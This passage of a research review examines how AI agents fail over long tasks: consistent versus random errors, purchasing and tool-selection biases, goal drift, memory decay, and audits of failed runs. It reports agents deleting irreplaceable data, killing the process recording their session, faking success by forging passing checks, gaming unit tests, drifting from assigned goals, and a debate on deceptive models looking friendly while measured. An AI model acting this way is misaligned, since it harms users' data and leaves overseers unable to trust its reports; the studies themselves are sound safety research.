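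This can make larger models look less consistent when they are more consistent. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 20 questions out of 100, and gets another 30 wrong once in ten attempts. Its error-incoherence is about 13%. A large model is always wrong on only 2 questions, and gets another 10 wrong once in ten attempts. It makes a third as many inconsistent errors as the small model, but its error-incoherence is about 33%, because it makes only a tenth as many consistent errors.

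Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. So larger models did not behave less consistently. At most, a larger share of their remaining errors was inconsistent.

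The finding about reasoning length holds up better. Accuracy falls on questions that need longer reasoning, but on a single question, lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence. Accuracy also hardly differed between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In a revised blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding.

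### From inconsistent errors to industrial accidents

The blog post illustrates the forecast with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. RobertM (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the experiments provide almost no evidence about such cases. In RobertM's view, the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday one. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by the technical definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals contrary to its users' interests.

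Two replies from the paper's side conceded part of this criticism. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The other apologised for a hastily written blog post and announced a revision. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the conference listing still uses "incoherence", while the later text uses "error-incoherence".

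The second reply defended the forecast itself. It argued that trends in the losses of small models have often continued in much larger ones, so measured trends in the two parts of the error may be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. It also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies and change over time. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, gave another reason to take the results seriously. If AI systems become competent before they acquire the right goals, their failures should be consistent, so inconsistent failures are evidence against that picture, though Johnston called the evidence extremely weak.

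A more specific dispute is whether deception would show up as bias. The second reply held that it would, since a deceptive AI would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. RobertM argued, in an exchange with Johnston, that such an AI would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring. RobertM seems to be right, because an error with a specific trigger, like the purchasing agent's misreading of case prices, is perfectly consistent but won't appear in a test that never includes the trigger.

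These experiments measure error-incoherence one task at a time, which is their most serious problem for studying small biases in long-running agents. The purchasing agent that overpays by $0.50 on average, with noise of $5, has an error-incoherence of 99% on a single order. Over 1,000 orders, the bias adds up faster than the noise, and the error-incoherence of total spending is only 9%. Variance can therefore dominate on each task even when a persistent bias causes most of the loss over a year.

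Consistent errors can also cancel out, which the method misses because it squares the bias on each question before adding, discarding its direction. Suppose an agent always pays one supplier $1 too much and another $1 too little for the same goods. Its error-incoherence is 0 because every error repeats exactly, but if it places equal numbers of orders with each supplier, the company loses nothing overall. Bias in this sense means that an error recurs when the agent faces the same choice again. The paper does not measure tilt, the tendency of errors to lean the same way across different choices.

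The measure also doesn't account for harm. Every wrong option on a multiple-choice test counts the same, and so does every failed unit test, whether the code displays the wrong date or deletes a customer's records. The forecast of industrial accidents concerns rare large errors, which a benchmark of this kind could not detect even if they were common enough to appear.

The split between bias and variance also depends on the target. If an agent games a set of unit tests and passes them in every run, it has no error when measured against the tests, but a large error, all of it bias, when measured against what the user wanted. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from the objective itself being wrong. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where it is not, they expect it to dominate eventually,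 as better models eliminate the other errors. If so, the worst failures of very capable agents in a badly specified job would be consistent ones, and the researchers conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

Errors that vary from run to run can still have a consistent cause. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes agents that lose track of an early instruction, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have everything they need and still choose badly. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the measured incoherence, and proposes repeating the instruction just before the decisive step to see whether the error goes away. If the prediction is right, an agent may forget its instructions in every long run and then do something different each time, so its errors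 would look random even though a developer could fix them all in the same way.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of experiments on models from 2026, but several studies separate consistent from inconsistent errors in other ways. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities from which it could be calculated. The gap between the direct answer and the calculated one measures how incoherent a model's probabilities are. Potash worded some of the questions in three ways to see how much of the gap persisted.

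Rewording noise was larger than the persistent part in every model. When both are squared, as for error-incoherence, noise makes up about 55% of the total in DeepSeek V4-Pro, 80% in GPT-6.1 Sol and practically 100% in Claude Opus 5.5, though the last figure is uncertain. The direction of the persistent gaps mostly varied from question to question. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were slightly higher on average than its calculated ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were slightly lower, but this average difference was a small part of the total, so most of the consistent error was not in one direction. Potash also found no relation between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence. This fits poorly with the earlier result, although a model's disagreement with itself is a different quantity from its error on a benchmark.

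Some apparent inconsistency comes from the questions. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that were meant to be clear and to have either high stakes or an obvious answer. They asked 16 chat models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. These were single questions rather than long tasks, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

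An agent's behaviour can vary without affecting the outcome. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, but variation in the details did not.

In other studies, errors were concentrated in particular situations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in mathematical problems and found that a few values caused most of the failures. Taking more samples filtered out random errors but not these. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined 53,382 decisions in which one of 14 fast AI systems had all the facts right but chose the wrong action. Of these errors, 56% occurred in situations where at least half of the systems made this kind of mistake, compared with 16% expected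 by chance. All 14 failed in the same 141 situations. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before it acts, chose correctly in 88% of situations overall but in only 40% of those 141. A company that runs several different models to protect against shared errors would get less protection in such situations than the models' average accuracy suggests.

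## Experiments on fixed preferences and on drift during a run

Finding a tilt takes a different kind of experiment. Researchers change a feature that shouldn't affect the agent's choices and check whether it does. For example, suppose an agent shops for toothpaste from the same eight products, shown in a new random order each time. A product's position is then unrelated to its quality, so an agent that keeps buying from the top row more than half the time must prefer that position.

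### Shopping agents

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for such tests in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, the team generated 500 pages, randomly assigning the products' positions and labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", and making random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. An agent looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one item for a typical customer.

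The team then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard economic model of choice. It gives each product a score U, which adds up separate contributions from position, labels, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The probability that the agent buys product j is

P(j) = e<sup>U<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>U<sub>k</sub></sup>,

where the sum runs over all eight products. Because positions and labels vary at random, their contributions measure what they do to the choice, and not the quality of the products that happen to carry them.

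| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from the top row if all products were identical | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Favoured columns | Second and third | First | Third and fourth |
| Price increase that a move to the top row offsets | About 110% | About 90% | 17% |
| Chance of purchase with "Overall Pick", up from 10% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of purchase with "Sponsored", down from 10% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

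A preference for the top row costs the buyer nothing if the products are identical and the shop shuffles them. But if the shop charges 5% more for everything in the top row, the estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 still buys there 76% of the time, and so pays 3.8% more than necessary on average.

When Allouah and colleagues offered GPT-4o products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, it missed the cheaper one more than 25% of the time. This mistake always raises spending, so the losses add up even if the agent chooses at random among the more expensive products. The losses are small, though, since missing a 1% discount a quarter of the time adds 0.25% to spending.

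Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received the products as a text list instead of a page. But the preferences can change with the model version. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. A company that had corrected for the preview's preference would have made the bias worse after the update.

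The share of purchases is a poor measure of strong preferences, because it can't exceed 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured them in money instead. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six of the cues, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so these cues looked equally strong. The price increases needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

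A seller who charged 21.4% more would still win half the sales, and the agent would pay 10.7% more on average than if it always bought the cheaper product. The extra spending is a loss only if the added sentence carries no useful information, and a claim about sales may carry some. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, and the favourable wording still earned one of the largest premiums. The full set of cues was tested only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so current models may respond differently.

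Buecheler and colleagues also point out that a well-designed test can miss a bias. If the experimenter shows two products in each order equally often, an agent that always takes the first one will choose each product half the time, so its totals will look like those of an agent with no preference. To detect the bias, the experimenter has to count choices by position as well as by product.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

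Agents also choose between tools, such as weather services. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five services that do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service appeared once in each position. This separates a preference for a service from a preference for a position in the list.

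If an agent chooses service i in a fraction P<sub>i</sub> of cases and there are K services, the bias is

½ Σ |P<sub>i</sub> − 1/K|,

which is the share of choices that would have to move elsewhere to make the split even. An agent that always called the same one of five services would score 0.8. Averaging this measure with the equivalent one for positions, the seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp mainly favoured positions, while the largest Qwen3 model mainly favoured particular services.

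Five of the seven models tended to favour the same services. The best predictor of a choice was how closely a service's description matched the wording of the request, but the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training data can also create a preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of one service's descriptions, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

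Their remedy is to have a small model list the services that can do the job and then pick one at random. This replaces a consistent preference with random variation, which is fine if the services are equivalent. But if one of the five is slow or expensive, the agent will now call it a fifth of the time, and an agent that had learned to avoid it would score as biased because the reference is an even split. That reference is easy to compute but not always right for the user.

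Later work has looked more closely at tool descriptions, which tool providers usually write themselves. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), which studies tools that agents reach through a common connection standard, cites evidence that editing a description can increase a tool's use more than tenfold. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured the effect of praise that contains no facts, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. When the descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool in the list about 86% of the time. In a less controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time.

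Wang also tested whether praise can lead an agent to choose a tool that cannot do the job. It never did when the tool covered the wrong region or language. When the tool's numerical limit was too low, praise raised nano's rate of wrong choices from 16% to 51%. For a task with a 300 MB file, nano chose a praised service with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials, up from 50% without praise. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%.

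In the same trials, where the praised tool's limit was too low, nano strongly favoured the second position instead of the first. A bias measured on identical options may therefore reverse when the options differ. To find out how much harm a bias causes, a developer has to measure it on the kind of choice the agent will face.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

All these experiments test single choices. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies a bias that grows, by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, assigns it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and can buy or sell shares. Some companies suit the assigned goal and others suit a competing one,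 such as profit, so the agent can't serve both goals with the same money.

Over 30 steps, the agent then receives messages that favour the competing goal. Pension funds complain about poor returns, and news articles praise more profitable rivals. Colleagues also interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent has departed from its original goal, further articles approve of the new strategy. No message tells it to change its goal.

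For each run, Arike and colleagues calculated the fraction of the available money that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, φ<sub>e</sub>, and compared it with the same fraction in a run without pressure, φ<sub>b</sub>. The drift score is

max(0, φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>).

If the agent invests 80% of its money as instructed when there is no pressure and 60% when there is, the score is 0.2. The team averaged the scores over 20 runs with different random seeds.

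Because movement towards the assigned goal counts as zero, noise alone produces a positive average. An agent whose investments fluctuate around the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.1 would score about 0.04. But fluctuations that balance out cannot produce an average above 0.5. When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, which proves that their deviations tended away from the goal. The score doesn't prove that all the money went to the competing goal, because uninvested money also counts as drift.

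When the goals were reversed, the scores were lower, at 0.25 to 0.37. The agents drifted from both profit and low emissions when the messages favoured the other goal, so a fixed preference for one kind of company can't explain all of this drift. Such a preference may explain why drift from the profit goal was stronger, although Arike and colleagues note that the messages in that version may have been more persuasive.

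Firmer instructions, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift in every model and nearly eliminated it in some cases. They worked best on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two most capable of the four models.

A harder version tests whether an agent can stop pursuing a temporary goal. The instructions tell it to pursue profit until, for example, the fund reaches a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the team scored the ten steps after it. Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, even without pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, including runs of more than 100,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

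Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell shares they already held than by buying new ones of the wrong kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely as instructed but kept more of its old holdings the longer the profit phase lasted, so checking only its purchases would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

### What causes the drift

Agents may drift because, after a long profit phase, their instructions lie tens of thousands of tokens back. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply, so length alone explains little of it. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old shares, which did not fall sharply.

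Another possible cause is that the agent imitates the pattern of its earlier actions. To test this, the team replaced those actions with random strings and left the incoming messages in place. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies in the history, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't pursuing any other goal. The experiment therefore shows that agents copy their own past behaviour, not that they lean towards profit. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the team calls the result "only suggestive evidence".

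In a third test, two models each continued from a profit phase that the other had carried out. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's phase, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, but a follow-up study used this test as its main experiment and found larger effects.

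### Inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used firmer instructions than the original study and measured the whole portfolio each quarter, so that an agent could return to a score of zero by correcting its course. Every newer model stayed close to zero under 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, and only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

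The team then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and let each newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure from a clean start, continued in the wrong direction and mostly drifted further. Versions that reason before acting did better, but those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and failed to bring the portfolio back to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

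This is a shared direction that passes from one agent to another. It would affect any company that hands long jobs from a cheap model to a better one, or upgrades its model partway through one. However, all the takeovers followed a single run by GPT-4o mini, so the results may partly reflect that run.

Models found it harder to recover in the task with a temporary goal. After GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step first phase and ten further steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next ten steps. The others invested new money correctly but kept their old shares. Unclear instructions may explain some of this. In the pressure experiment, GPT-5-mini had struggled to recover, but it did so consistently once the instructions said that the budget included shares already held.

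An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to assign it the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A general tendency to follow the system prompt does not explain which models resist drift, because Qwen3-235B was one of the most prone to inherited drift yet was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user's message openly contradicted it.

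In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, nearly all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. The task was simpler, since the agent only had to sort a queue. Drift was measured against the agent's assigned goal, which was to treat insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent with a high drift score may therefore be doing what most people would want.

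In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, models made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers in their own history. This resembles inherited drift, but the team recorded only whether each sum was right, not whether it was too high or too low. Their result shows that errors lead to more errors, but these could cancel out. In the trading simulation, the history was biased in one direction, and the models that followed it showed the same bias. Chen and colleagues also treat goal drift as separate from declining accuracy.

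### Agents with long-lived memory

An agent that works for months can't keep its whole history in view, so it stores notes or searches old records. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested whether such agents get worse with time even though the underlying model doesn't change. They gave ten memory systems 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens in all, and asked factual questions at ten points along the way. Accuracy generally declined, for four different reasons:

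- Compression loses facts when the agent summarises or rewrites its notes.
- Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out the right one.
- Revision errors occur when the agent gives a value that has since changed.
- Maintenance losses follow events such as replacing the model that keeps the notes.

Memory systems often avoid either losing facts or returning outdated ones, but not both. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model, a system that stored every conversation and searched it lost no facts, but it gave an outdated value for 56% of questions about changed facts. A system that repeatedly condensed its notes gave outdated values only 13% of the time, but it lost 88% of the facts.

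However, decline is not inevitable. When Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost 1% of the facts and gave outdated values 4% of the time. GPT-4o mini, using the same system, lost 76% of the facts and gave outdated values 50% of the time. Using a better model helped much less when the model only read search results, because it could not use records the search had missed.

Some of these errors could consistently push the agent's decisions in one direction. If prices have risen since the purchasing agent made its notes, every outdated price is too low, and the agent will keep turning down fair offers. Other errors, such as confusing two departments' budgets, may lead it to spend too much or too little. Zhu and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results show that accuracy declined but not how many of the errors were in the same direction.

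### The figures in "Agent Drift"

The best-known figures on decline over long deployments come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* simulated all 847 of its workflows, over periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months, using assumed "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. Its limitations section is easy to misread as describing real deployments, since it mentions observation windows of 18 months and data from financial services. The projected 42% fall in task success and the projection that drift affects nearly half of agents by 600 interactions therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions.

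The comparison is also partly circular. It sorts simulated workflows by a stability index and reports that the unstable ones need three times as much human intervention, but the rate of human intervention is part of the index. The index measures change in any direction since an agent's first 20 interactions, so it responds to random variation but doesn't detect a bias present from the start.

### Holding out over many turns

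*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 real runs by eight models. The experiment adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2. The rules allowed it to claim at any time, so the experiment tests whether an agent holds out for the larger reward, not whether it obeys a rule.

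Agents claimed early in 17.6% of runs. About 6.2% of runs ended at the first step, and after that the risk averaged about 0.7% per step. Among agents instructed to play a particular character, the odds of claiming at any given step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior.

These differences make the overall curve hard to interpret, because the average risk can fall just from the agents playing children dropping out first. Zhao raised the same problem with METR's data. A rising risk is more informative, since a mixture of agents with constant risks can only produce a falling one. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, had a second peak in claims late in the run, so the risk must have increased in some of their runs. But an early claim forfeits the larger reward in a single step, and the agents' earlier decisions to wait had not reduced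 their reward. The late peak is therefore evidence of a growing chance of sudden loss.

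## What annotators found in failed runs

Controlled experiments can show that agents make a certain kind of error, but not how often they make it in ordinary work. To find that out, researchers read the logs of completed runs and mark the steps where the agent went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs this way in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks from Terminal-Bench (in which agents work at a command line), 565 were software tasks from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 were biological data analyses. The first two kinds averaged about 30 steps, and the longest runs had 200.

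The annotators' results give some support to both explanations for failure, rare large errors and small persistent biases. Of the runs with an identifiable mistake, 69.5% never recovered after the first one, but about 43% of failed runs had no identifiable mistake.

### How a step counts as wrong

In this study, a wrong step must meet three conditions. The agent must have made a decision that changes something, such as editing a file, rather than just looked at information. The decision must have been wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The earliest wrong step is the run's first mistake.

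Two annotators independently searched each run for mistakes, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. That is fairly high for such a difficult judgement. On the science runs, however, the annotators could see a language model's suggestions, which may have nudged them towards the same answers.

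The third condition rules out most small persistent biases. A purchasing agent that pays fifty cents too much can still complete its job, so an annotator following this rule would label all its orders correct.

Rahman and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify 6,967 wrong steps into 78 types. A second model often chose a different type (kappa 0.30) but agreed much more on the ten broad families (0.66). Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A rejected command in a log therefore often results from an earlier mistake in reasoning or planning.

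### Runs with and without a turning point

The published counts divide the runs as follows.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong step | 343 | 779 |
| No wrong step | 808 | 588 |

The 69.5% figure comes from the top row and is mostly about computer use. Software agents solved the task in 72% of runs with a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback, since a failing test reveals an error the agent overlooked. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference within either domain. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as directional because the samples are smaller.

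These recovery rates are hard to interpret without the success rates of runs that had no mistakes. The paper's figures imply that agents solved about 76% of such runs in software, only about four percentage points more than runs with a mistake. In computer use the gap was much larger, with agents solving about 50% of runs without a mistake and 19% of runs with one. Part of even that gap may come from task difficulty, since harder tasks probably cause both more mistakes and more failures.

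The 43% figure comes from the 588 failed runs in which annotators found no wrong step. These runs made up half of failures in software, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues interpret them as gradual failures, which build up over several weak decisions. We would expect gradual failures if small errors caused much of the loss, but the only evidence that these runs failed gradually is that annotators labelled every step correct. Nobody identified the weak decisions or measured their effect. Some of the runs may have failed gradually, but in others the task may have been beyond the agent or the annotators may have missed a mistake.

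In about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failure. Around half of those runs had no wrong step anywhere, so they could not have ended on one, and this inflates the 84% figure too.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied the same computer-use benchmark and reached a different result. They marked a decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three agent frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and made the final decisions. The median run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7. Half the runs were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

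In one run, an agent tried to switch to a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in 43% of computer-use failures, while Zhao and colleagues found one every time. The difference probably comes from the instructions to annotators rather than the agents, because the studies used the same benchmark and overlapping sets of models. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to identify the error that determined the failure, whereas Rahman and colleagues let them answer that there was none. The studies also defined errors differently. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, but only 23% of the solved computer-use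 runs in the other study contained a wrong step.

### Why wrong steps follow one another

A wrong step is much more likely after another wrong step. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. They conclude that errors spread, but these rates could arise even if no error caused another.

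Suppose 88% of runs never contain a wrong step, and in the other 12% every step has a 40% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. Across all runs, a step that follows a wrong one will be wrong 40% of the time, because wrong steps occur only in that 12% of runs. A step that follows a correct one will be wrong 3.0% of the time. These are almost exactly the software figures, even though no error in this example affects the next step.

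The real runs don't divide as neatly, since 46% of the software runs had at least one wrong step. But the example shows that pooled rates cannot separate causation from differences between runs. The labelling rule may also add to the clustering. If an agent starts on a hopeless approach and takes five more steps with it, an annotator may mark all six steps as wrong, though the agent made only one bad decision.

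Differences between tasks account for a great deal in the related problem of predicting whether a run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A program that assigns every run its task's failure rate uses no information about the individual run, but it will predict a higher risk for a failed run than for a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half.

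Published predictors often score between 85% and 94% on this measure. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions scored only 50% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. So if some runs are bad from the beginning, the monitors they tested detected little sign of it early on beyond the difficulty of the task. The signal becomes stronger later in the run, which could be because errors build up or because existing errors become visible.

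Experiments provide better evidence of causation. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into a model's history. They also removed old turns so that Gemma 3 12B received only the most recent ones. It then worked accurately for longer, although a shorter history may help for reasons besides containing fewer errors. Asking models to check their own work did not solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text into the history damaged a model's running count much more than its handling of the current item.

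The contents of the history can therefore cause later errors. But the roughly fourteenfold and elevenfold increases that Rahman and colleagues observed don't measure this effect, which could be much smaller. They also don't show that successive errors are in the same direction.

### Unsafe actions

Rahman and colleagues separately searched all runs, including successful ones, for unsafe actions. Their main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65, or about one in 1,200 steps. It classified none as necessary and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common types were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

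One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its session and still passed.

This is direct evidence that rare large errors happen and that success rates can hide them. How often they happen is less clear, because the number of solved runs with an irreversible destructive action ranged from 3 to 14 out of roughly 1,150, depending on the judge. The audit also graded severity but didn't quantify the losses, and estimating expected loss requires both their frequency and their size.

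The annotators labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. These labels may be right, because an agent may delete someone's data and still complete its task. But a monitor trained only on such labels would learn to accept many of the most harmful actions. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of them.

Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources. If a full disk regularly leads an agent to delete files, the error is rare and large but not random, like the purchasing agent's misreading of case prices. A tester could check for it by filling the disk on purpose.

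Zhao and colleagues found that agents also faked success in 26% of failed runs, for example by submitting placeholder results or forging a passing check. In 84% of those cases, the faking began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its original cause. These errors all go in the same direction, making the work look more complete than it is.

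### Finding the first mistake automatically

If a model could reliably find the first mistake, developers could analyse far more runs than people can read. To test whether models can do this, Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to find the first wrong step in the failed ones. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose exactly the right step.

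| Judge | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 39% |

The science runs were much shorter, with a median of about ten steps in the failed ones, so the judges had fewer steps to choose from. On the longer runs, the judges often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the labelled mistake in 49% of the software runs. The human annotators did not always agree on the exact step, so some of the judges' answers that were counted as wrong may be reasonable. Newer models may do better.

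Deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all looks easier mainly because of how the test was scored. Rahman and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that contained a mistake with the share of runs containing a mistake that the judge flagged. The best judge scored 88% in computer use, but 75% of those runs contained a mistake, so a program that flagged every run would score 86%. In software, the best judge scored 70%, and flagging every run would score 68%.

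The judges also erred in opposite directions. In software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the bad runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and nearly as large a share of its alarms were false.

Rahman and colleagues then used 1,904 labelled runs to train Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that labels every step of a run. Most steps are correct, so a model can look accurate by never reporting a mistake. To prevent this, they calculated the main part of the reward on failed runs by multiplying the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct by the share of wrong steps that it labelled wrong. A model that labels every step as correct scores zero on this product, but would score 0.5 if the two shares were averaged.

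Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in science, which its training data did not cover. This suggests that the judges lacked suitable training more than they lacked general ability. However, Scout may also have learned the annotators' conventions, which the other models received only through a written prompt.

The team also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, while choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, only three more tasks than with Gemini 3 Flash. On the science benchmark, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

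Scout made these choices by estimating whether a whole run was correct, so the gains are evidence that it can recognise good runs, not that finding the first mistake would have made a bad run succeed. Scout would also not help against a bias that every attempt shares, such as overpaying by fifty cents, unless it had been trained to recognise that bias.

### Faults in multi-agent systems

Wang and colleagues, whose study described the renamed "Alex Turner" account, also examined what happens between an error and the eventual failure. They analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the main collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

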